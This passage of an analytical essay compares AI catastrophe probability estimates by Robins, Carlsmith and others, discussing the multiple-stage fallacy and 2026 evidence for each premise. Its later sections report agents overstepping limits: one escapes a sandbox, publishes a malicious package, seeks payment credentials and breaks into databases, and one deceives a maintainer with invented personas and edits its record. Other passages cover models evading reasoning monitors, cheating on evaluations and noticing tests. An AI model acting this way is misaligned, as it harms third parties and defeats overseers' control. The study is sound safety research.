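Liam Robins, a blogger, published a probability for every stage in 2025 and again in 2026 and explained each change, so readers can recalculate his totals and see which stages changed them. Carlsmith, by contrast, gave no new figures for his premises when he raised his total, and the Good Judgment panel's membership changed between its two rounds. Robins has no special authority on the subject. When he made the first estimate, he was a mathematics student at George Washington University, and he wrote that he had little technical knowledge and no inside information from the AI companies.

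### Eleven ways to avoid catastrophe

Robins took his stages from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira lists eleven claims, each describing a way catastrophe could be avoided. He calls them stops on a "Doom Train", and anyone who doesn't expect doom has to get off at one of them. A higher probability on this list therefore means a lower risk of catastrophe, the reverse of Carlsmith's list.

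In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins merged claims 5 and 6 and gave no probability for claim 11, which is that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning. He kept this structure when he returned to the list fourteen months later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 15% | 5% |
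| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 and 6. Humans catch and stop a misaligned AI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once that is solved, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
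| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| *Result of the stages* | 30.6% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| *Final estimate* | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

June 2025 has two columns because Robins revised his estimate after publishing the first post. He originally reached 50% for claim 7 by adding three possibilities: that AI has no goals of its own (2%), that it turns out aligned without special effort (40%), and that it is misaligned but has no wish to expand (8%). After reading an Anthropic paper on misaligned behaviour in AI agents, he cut the 40% to 15%, as he explained on Shapira's podcast, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He updated the post on his own blog and changed the figure in its title to 3.38%, but the title of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still says 2.76%.

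To combine the claims, he drew a flowchart. Simply multiplying the chances of staying on the train at every stop would be a mistake, because claim 9 matters only if the AI is safe in the first place. For 2026, the calculation goes like this:

- AGI arrives by 2040 and goes far beyond human intelligence: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.
- If so, the chance that none of claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 makes the AI safe is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.505.
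- An unsafe AI leads to doom unless humans stop it or it spares them: 0.505 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.350.
- A safe AI still leads to doom if peace doesn't follow: 0.495 × 0.20 = 0.099.
- The total is 0.9405 × (0.350 + 0.099) = 0.422.

The same steps reproduce both of his 2025 results to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

About 9 of the 42 percentage points come from futures in which the AI is safe, though this depends on how one reads claim 9, which says that a "utopian future" would follow once someone had aligned a superintelligence. In 2025, Robins gave this claim an 80% chance, and the flowchart counts the other 20% as doom. In 2026 he explained that a future can be far from ideal without being doom. That should have made claim 9 easier to satisfy, but he left it at 80%. As a result, even if alignment were guaranteed to succeed, the flowchart would still give a 19% chance of doom,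 which is higher than his final estimate.

Shapira warned Robins that the stops aren't independent and that their probabilities don't multiply neatly. Multiplying them works if each figure assumes that the earlier stops have failed, but some of Robins's figures probably don't. An AI that becomes good because it is intelligent would also look like one aligned without special effort, so once claim 4 has failed, the 15% for alignment by default inside claim 7 should probably be lower, and the risk higher.

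### What changed in the stages

Robins became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He still thought a technical dead end or a recession could slow progress for a while.

Robins lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15% for two reasons. He had drifted away from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover. AI systems had also become more intelligent and still did things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. He called this evidence fairly weak, and it may have mattered even less than he thought, because he was already open to a lower figure in July 2025. When Shapira pointed out that some psychopaths are cleverer than almost everyone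 else and never reform, Robins replied that someone could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%, though he wanted to hear from a defender of the claim first.

Robins became more optimistic about stopping a misaligned AI. There had been several warning shots, and companies and governments had responded to them, whereas many people had feared that AI would go straight from harmless to unstoppable, leaving no time to react. He wrote that the year had "disproven" the fear of a sudden jump, which is too strong, because incidents with today's systems can't rule out a jump later. His estimate was more cautious than his wording, since he still gave a 70% chance that humans would fail to stop a misaligned AI.

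Robins kept the probability that alignment is tractable at 20%. He doubted that any group could permanently control beings much smarter and faster than itself, but hoped that someone might find better techniques. He also left claim 7 at 25%, which is odd. If an AI knowingly breaking into databases is evidence against the idea that intelligence brings goodness, it is at least as much evidence against alignment by default, but he counted it only against the first idea.

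Warning shots can raise or lower an estimate, and in Robins's figures the two effects almost cancel. By itself, his lower figure for moral goodness would have raised the result of the stages from 37.5% to 42.0%, while his higher figure for stopping a misaligned AI would have lowered it to 34.1%. Together they bring it to 37.8%, so nearly all the rise to 42.2% comes from his greater confidence that AGI will arrive in time.

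Although the changes in Robins's estimates cancel out, his estimate of the chance of a close call, in which a dangerous AI emerges but doesn't cause doom, doubled from 7.3% to 14.6%.

### Why the final estimate rose fivefold

Robins did not accept the result of the stages as his final answer in either year. In 2025, he multiplied it by three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together these cut the estimate to 9% of its original value, from 37.5% to 3.38%.

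In 2026, he dropped the discounts for past predictions and for insiders. He replaced the superforecaster discount with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their median estimate of 0.88% and 40% to his own:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had applied the new formula to his old stages, he would have got 15.5%. By this count, the changed stages account for about 2 of the 14 points by which his estimate rose. If he had instead updated the stages and kept the old discounts, he would have got 3.8%, so the stages would account for only 0.4 points and the new formula for the rest.

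Neither order is more correct. Each point added to the result of the stages adds 0.09 points to the final estimate under the old discounts and 0.4 points under the new formula, so counting the same change of mind last makes it look more than four times as large. Ratios mostly avoid this problem, since the new stages multiply the final estimate by 1.12 in either order. Overall, his final estimate became about 5.2 times as large. The table applies his changes one at a time, starting with the method.

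| Change | Estimate afterwards | Multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point, June 2025 | 3.4% | |
| Drop the discount for past predictions | 4.5% | 1.33 |
| Drop the discount for insiders | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Average with superforecasters instead of discounting | 15.5% | 2.07 |
| Update the stages | 17.4% | 1.12 |

Robins himself also attributes most of the increase to a change of method, though the new estimate includes some new evidence. The 0.88% comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. In 2025 he used 0.12%, from the sceptical side of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The newer figure makes little difference, because putting 0.12% into the new formula would still give 17.0%.

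The weight given to superforecasters matters much more. Robins described his old discount of 0.2 as giving them 80% of the weight, which is right if one rounds their estimate down to zero. If he had kept the weight at 80% in the new formula, his estimate would have been 9.1%. He lowered it partly because of new evidence that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

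He had also started to reduce the discounts long before the second post. During the podcast in July 2025, Shapira persuaded him to change them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate from 3% to 8% without any change to the stages. He heard some new information, such as a former White House security official's endorsement of a book warning about AI, but mostly he reconsidered how much weight to give other people's opinions. In his 2026 post, he measures the rise from 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%.

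### Whether the old discounts deserved to go

Robins made a mathematical error when he applied his three discounts in 2025. He called them Bayes factors, which compare how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds, but he multiplied the probability, taking 37.5% times the combined discount of 0.09 to get 3.38%. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.60 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, so even someone who fully accepted his discounts should have arrived at a probability of 5.1%.

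It is also doubtful that Robins chose the discounts independently of the answer. A reader of the first post guessed that he would have picked different ones if his stages had given a different result. On the podcast, he denied working backwards from his gut feeling of 3%, and said he had that feeling because he was already taking these considerations into account. But in 2026, he recalled applying the discounts because the undiscounted figure "seemed far too high for me". He seems to have lowered his estimate at least partly because he wasn't frightened yet, whereas Carlsmith had raised his because he expected to be frightened when powerful systems arrived.

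To justify dropping the discount for failed past predictions, Robins argued that most earlier prophets of doom knew little about the science they feared, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. The only comparable case he could find was nuclear weapons. The difference in expertise is a fair reason to give the old failures less weight, but a single comparable case is little evidence of how often such experts are right.

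He added that humanity's survival so far is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had died out. That is true of extinction, but the failed predictions he listed in 2025 included Malthusian warnings about overpopulation and forecasts of worldwide totalitarianism. People would have lived to record those disasters, so their absence is some evidence of safety. A better reason to drop the discount is that he had already counted it, since the sceptics behind his 0.12% also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

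Robins gave two reasons for dropping the discount for insiders, and they don't fit together well. He called his earlier trust in them politically naive, since developers might see the danger and carry on because of competition, and officials might miss it or be afraid to mention it. He also said that insiders were no longer silent, citing a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow development. Under the expected-evidence rule, if such warnings are evidence of danger, silence must have been at least slight evidence of safety, so he can't count the warnings while giving the earlier silence no weight. He could consistently have used a weaker discount in 2025 and an increase in 2026, but he removed the factor instead.

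He still deferred somewhat to superforecasters, reasonably, but worried that people who had underestimated AI progress might also underestimate its risks. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress more than AI experts had. But Robins disagrees with superforecasters mainly about what happens after AGI arrives. AI experts were also far below his 42%, with a median of 2% by 2050 in the survey he used, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

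The two numbers he averaged also measure different things, since the survey question was about mass deaths, not a permanent takeover. Robins discussed a narrow definition of doom, limited to extinction, and a broader one that includes a stable dictatorship, but didn't say which one his figure uses.

The type of average affects Robins's final estimate more than any of this. He averaged the probabilities directly, with 40% of the weight on his own 42%, so the result could never fall below 16.9%, even if superforecasters had put the risk at zero. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would give more influence to very small probabilities. The superforecasters' odds are about 1 to 113 and his own are about 1 to 1.4, so the same 60% and 40% weights would give odds of about 1 to 19, or a probability of 4.9%. That is 12.5 percentage points lower than his estimate of 17.4%. Robins acknowledged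 that he could have combined the estimates logarithmically and that his choice was largely arbitrary.

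## Whether splitting an argument into stages lowers the answer

Robins's 42% became 17% because of how he averaged it with other people's estimates. Critics of Carlsmith object to an earlier step, multiplying the probabilities of the stages, because they think forecasters who split any event into stages usually get too low a probability. If they are right, part of Carlsmith's increase from 5% to above 10% may be a correction for this bias and not evidence about AI.

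### Yudkowsky's three errors

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. When Yudkowsky criticised this forecast on Facebook in 2016, Trump had already done the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would do the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three errors.

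One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the later stages from what he believed in 2015, not from what he would believe if Trump had already passed the earlier ones. Conditioning is hard even for people who know they should do it, because they change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. By his own account, Carlsmith made a similar mistake when he failed to anticipate how frightened he would be once APS systems were feasible. But a forecaster can make this mistake with only two stages, so using six isn't necessarily the cause.

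Another error is reluctance to assign extreme probabilities. Most people would struggle to say whether a single stage deserves 90% or 99%, yet using 99% for each of ten stages raises the final answer from 35% to 90%. To match the markets' 74%, Silver would have needed something like 90% and 80% for his last two stages, and Yudkowsky thought those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. He believed that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one just by adding stages.

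The last error is to ignore routes that skip a stage, as the boiler's owner did when she left out the burst pipe. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case.

Trump's success is weak evidence against Silver's method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump could have passed four stages, including narrowly, while traders in the markets knew how he had passed them.

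### One cause behind several stages

Kokotajlo pointed out that several of Carlsmith's premises depend on the same warning shots. To see why this matters, suppose the first three premises are true in 200 futures, and governments heed warnings in 100 of them.

| | Governments heed warnings | Governments ignore them | All futures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Futures | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 90% | 65% |
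| Chance that such damage would lead to disempowerment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Futures with the damage | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Futures with disempowerment | 4 | 63 | 67 |

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of future to expect might average each pair of chances and get 65% and 40%, the same figures Carlsmith gave for premises 4 and 5. Multiplying them gives 26%, or 52 futures out of 200. But humanity loses control in 67 of the 200 futures, or 33.5%.

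The forecaster's 40% is too low. Governments ignore warnings in half of all the futures but in 90 of the 130 where the damage happens, so the damage is evidence that governments are careless. Given the damage, the chance of disempowerment is 67 in 130, or 51.5%. As with the boiler, multiplying works once the second figure takes the first stage into account, and 65% times 51.5% gives the correct 33.5%. Replacing 40% with 51.5%, and changing nothing else, would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.6%.

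Carlsmith may have made a mistake of this kind. In his replies to Soares, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in November 2021, he wrote that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. He announced his higher total in the Harvard lecture of March 2022 and added it to his report that May. He never said he had made this revision, and it could have doubled the total by itself only if he had raised premise 5 to 78%. Still, the closer link is a reason to raise premise 5 that concerns how the stages fit together, not any new fact about AI.

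Properly conditioning on earlier stages can also lower the estimate for a later one. Carlsmith asked Soares to imagine a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people before humans regain control by shutting down the internet. Carlsmith could easily see this leading to bans on research and to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres, which would make the next stage less likely. Soares agreed that this event might change people's minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of that much harm and no more.

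Soares thought a shared cause would usually raise the later probabilities. If the first few items on a list of surprising events come true, whoever wrote the list probably had some real insight, and the remaining items deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed and suggested some possible causes: very fast progress in AI, general incompetence in how society responds, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He added that the difficulty of alignment and the timing of the technology seem largely independent. A forecaster who suspects a shared cause can make it a separate premise, as the table does with governments.

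### Which side needs everything to go right

As a rule of thumb for the size of the bias, Soares suggested that people who try to seem reasonably uncertain about each stage will drift towards 50%, so the final estimate from an argument with n stages will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the format.

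An argument split into many stages can still produce a high estimate. Thorstad and Kokotajlo both assigned probabilities to the same six premises, which multiplied to 0.00002% for Thorstad and about 44% for Kokotajlo. Robins used more stages and got 42%, partly because he gave three of the possible ways to avoid catastrophe only a 1% chance each.

Soares's deeper objection was that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen. Soares thought survival required more, and that the argument for catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough. In his illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and multiplying them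 gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If meeting all three conditions guaranteed survival, and missing any of them still left a 30% chance, the total chance of survival would be 46%, about twice Soares's figure. Like Carlsmith's premises, Soares's example leaves out alternative routes, but here they are routes to survival, so the omission makes catastrophe look more likely.

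Lifland also started from success, asking how the world could reach a point where nobody would ever deploy a disempowering AI. He compared the problem to a board game, where a good player aims for a position from which winning is nearly assured. Carlsmith thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

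Disjunctive arguments invite the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance because they are reluctant to go lower. The chance that at least one happens is 65%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the correct answer is just under 10%. The calculation is the same as for the ten stages at 90% and 99%, with success and failure swapped.

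The two framings agree when the forecaster counts every route and conditions every figure properly. When they disagree, it helps to ask which routes one of them leaves out. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith argued that almost any story of AI taking over includes premises 4 to 6, and that his deadline was generous, so a missed route would mostly have to bypass premise 2 or 3. He didn't think such routes made up more than about half the risk. If they did make up half, counting them could double the estimate to 10%.

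### What Carlsmith's own checks can show

Carlsmith responded to these objections in 2021 by adding an appendix to his report. The version with three premises gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. He also reworded both versions so that each premise described a way of staying safe, and got about 95% for avoiding catastrophe.

The reversed versions add very little. Each of their probabilities is 100% minus the original, so 65%, 35% and 20% become 35%, 65% and 80%, and the answer had to be 95%. Soares also pointed out that survival in these versions requires only one premise to hold, so they don't address his complaint. Carlsmith replied that he had mainly wanted to guard against a different bias, the feeling that it is virtuous to be sceptical and so to give any claim a low probability.

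The three-premise version is a better check. If Carlsmith's estimates had drifted towards 50% at every stage, the shorter version should have given a noticeably higher answer than the longer one, and it didn't. But he had deliberately made the two versions agree, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. It does show that, at the time, he found 20% an acceptable estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the systems were feasible and alignment was hard.

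A convincing test would randomly assign people to the three-premise or six-premise version of the argument. Nearly all of Carlsmith's reviewers worked through the same six premises, so their answers can't show whether the number of premises matters. Soares tried both versions himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% from quick estimates for the six. The difference is modest, and the test wasn't blind because he had predicted that the longer version would give a lower answer.

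The gap was bigger for Kokotajlo, whose overall estimate was about one and a half times the product of his stage estimates, and for Garfinkel, whose overall estimate was about five times his product. It is therefore quite possible that splitting the argument into stages halved Carlsmith's original estimate. These gaps don't show which number was better, though, because an overall estimate can be wrong too.

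### In defence of stages

Some events require many things to happen, and a prediction of one should be broken into parts. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the skill lay in working out how many separate conditions an argument really has, and that three was close to the minimum for AI: the technology arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to cope.

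Using fewer premises can also hide conditions. Carlsmith suggested a two-stage argument in which the forecaster estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to expect doom if it arrives. The second estimate covers everything in premises 2 to 6, so someone who makes it in a single step may not notice how much they are assuming.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman objected to the word "fallacy" after Yudkowsky called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of people splitting estimates into stages, and whether it had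 helped them, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

One reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman had estimated about thirty probabilities, and the early ones implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people. Adjusting thirty figures for every explanation of this kind is daunting, even for someone trying to condition each one on the earlier steps.

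Some practical evidence supports using stages. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters routinely multiplied probabilities across stages. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, another commenter said that better forecasters often break questions down, and that this usefully lowers their estimates because people tend to overrate the chance of something dramatic happening. But the longest chain this commenter could remember using had four steps. Success with short chains on geopolitical questions gives only limited support to a six-stage estimate covering half a century.

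### What the superforecasters' totals suggest

According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's account of the project, Good Judgment first explained to its forecasters the worry that many premises lead to low totals. It then asked whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Telling forecasters what bias to look for could have encouraged them to report one.

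The superforecasters' estimates from September 2022 show little sign that splitting the argument into stages lowered their answers. For 13 of the 21, the stated total equals the product of their six stage estimates, allowing for rounding. Three stated a clearly higher total, including the two AI experts whose totals of 5% and 15% were far above their products, and one stated a lower total, 12% instead of 16%. The other four's answers can't be compared cleanly.

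Most of the discrepancies are in the direction the critics would expect, but there are very few of them. The 13 matches are hard to interpret, because a forecaster who multiplied the figures and wrote down the result would match perfectly without making a separate judgement.

### The dispute over the 80 percent

Critics sometimes cite a single premise as proof that the method failed. One critic on the forum LessWrong mocked Carlsmith's estimate for including only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. That figure would clearly have been a mistake if premise 2 had been about whether anyone would try.

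Another participant replied that premise 2 is about strong incentives to build APS systems, not about whether anyone tries, and that an APS system is much more specific than agentic AI. The critic accepted the correction, but the participant who made it still agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could take over even without those strong incentives. This participant would have put premise 2 at 90%, or perhaps 95%.

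A third participant thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it. They proposed counting incentives as strong if people spent more than $1 billion a year on building such systems, and said the world already met every reasonable definition they could think of. The defender of 90% had a much larger sum in mind, but readily agreed that people would already pay over $50 billion for a powerful APS system. The remaining doubt was that, by the time anyone can build an APS system, a different kind of AI that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive. That AI might, for example, do the same work without modelling what it could gain from power.

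So the two sides agreed about how much people want capable AI but disagreed about the premise. The premise is already true if "strong incentives" means heavy spending on AI agents, but if it means that APS systems will beat the alternatives once they are feasible, nobody can settle it until then. The wording matters more to the argument about Carlsmith's judgement than to his total estimate, which would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4% if premise 2 were certain. Carlsmith had encouraged others to write more precise versions of his premises but warned that too much precision can exclude some of the futures people worry about.

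## What evidence up to 2026 says about each premise

A premise can seem to come true just because people read it more generously than before. Keeping Carlsmith's 2021 wording for all six premises helps avoid this when comparing them with the record up to December 2026. Each has until 2070 to come true, so none can have failed yet, but the first two may already hold.

### Whether anyone can build APS systems

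Planning is the easiest part of the APS definition to check, because Carlsmith's standard for it was low. A system could qualify without lasting aims of its own, even if it planned only while working on an assigned task. In 2021 he thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

By 2026, companies were running language models as agents, which issue commands to a computer and use the results to choose what to do next. That year Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work without human input.

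In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a set-up mistake. It tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This required an email address, and registering one required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

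This is good evidence of strategic awareness as well as planning. Mythos 5 worked out what it could do with money, accounts and passwords, and tried to get them. The evidence is weaker because it kept saying it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Either it misunderstood its situation in an important way, or, as Anthropic suspects, it was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it continue.

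The evidence for advanced capability is less conclusive. Carlsmith's definition requires a system to be good enough to automate powerful tasks almost fully. The breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science that impressed Robins show that AI can do some research at a very high level. But proving a new theorem doesn't give anyone much power, and research usually also involves choosing what to work on and judging messy results.

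Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It completed some that no public model METR had tested could do, and the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its ability. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered. METR judged it unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

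METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed five months later. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

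The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even so, Ajeya Cotra, whose AI timelines model Carlsmith cited in 2021, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days earlier, the company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

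A research team that works twice as fast with AI is still a team of people, so its work isn't close to fully automated. On a generous reading of "some set of tasks", premise 1 is already true. On a strict reading it is still false, but it would stay false only if progress stalled just short of the required level for more than forty years, or if people stopped it. A probability of at least 95% seems reasonable, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

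### Whether people have strong incentives to build them

Customer spending on AI is growing rapidly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. These totals include chatbots, so they don't measure demand for agents alone. A better sign of demand for agents is that AI companies rely on them for some of their own most valuable work, which is how AI could speed up Anthropic's research.

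One of Carlsmith's 2021 reasons for doubting this premise now supports it. He thought the lack of planning and strategic awareness in AI systems at the time might be a clue about which kinds of AI would matter most to the economy. By the same reasoning, the agents that companies sell in 2026 are a clue that planning is worth paying for.

He also thought that fear of the risks, or moral concern for the systems themselves, might push developers towards other designs. Fear has had some effect. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI paused its use of a misaligned internal model while it built new safeguards, but OpenAI didn't give up on agents.

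The main remaining doubt is about wording, namely whether APS systems will beat the alternatives once they are feasible. It warrants perhaps another 5% of doubt. If premises 1 and 2 each have a 95% probability, the probability of both is about 90%, compared with Carlsmith's 52%.

### Whether a grasp of human values makes alignment easier

Before ChatGPT, many people worried that nobody could describe human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. In a parable by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building and throws her body clear. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had removed much of this difficulty because it could judge a described outcome about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He thought this gave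 developers something close to a working measure of human values, and that people who had regarded the lack of one as a central problem should have become less worried.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand what people value, since it would learn this as it learned everything else about the world. He saw the difficulty as making the AI care about those values, which are complicated and so leave a lot to get right. Barnett had tried to answer this objection in advance. He argued that a measure of human values that people can consult solves one part of the problem, whether or not the system cares about those values. He didn't claim that GPT-4's understanding made it safe.

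The two agree that knowing and caring are different, but they disagree about how much of the original problem was the lack of a usable measure. That disagreement is partly about what people wrote years earlier. Premise 3 depends more on whether a model that can judge an action correctly also acts on that judgement. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test this.

That month the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 hacking tests on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented people to press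 one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

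With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people.

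This result shows that a model can give the right answer to a moral question and then do the opposite during a task. That is a serious problem for anyone reassured by such answers, as Thorstad was by GPT-4o's. However, a plain instruction stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples, and when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models.

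Barnett's narrower point also still holds. Since a model often judges an attack correctly when asked, developers can have a second model check what an agent is about to do. Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors for blocking dangerous actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a different set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything in the exercise as unreal.

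### How hard alignment looks in 2026

Premise 3 holds only if unsafe systems look good enough to deploy, and the 2026 incidents support that part quite directly. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The problem was not limited to one company. One of AISI's ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

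But later models behaved better. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning that had helped Mythos 5 justify its actions. If the problem keeps shrinking, ordinary engineering may be enough to solve it, as Carlsmith hoped in 2021.

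Opus 5.5, which is newer still, never attacked in the AISI experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. As models improve, good results on such tests therefore become weaker evidence that the models are aligned.

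The incidents don't show models with secret plans. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to escape oversight. In the most worrying version of premise 3, a system behaves well until nobody can stop it, whereas these models misbehaved early and left a record. AISI's case is more worrying because Mythos 5 tried to deceive the people it met online. One agent also offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

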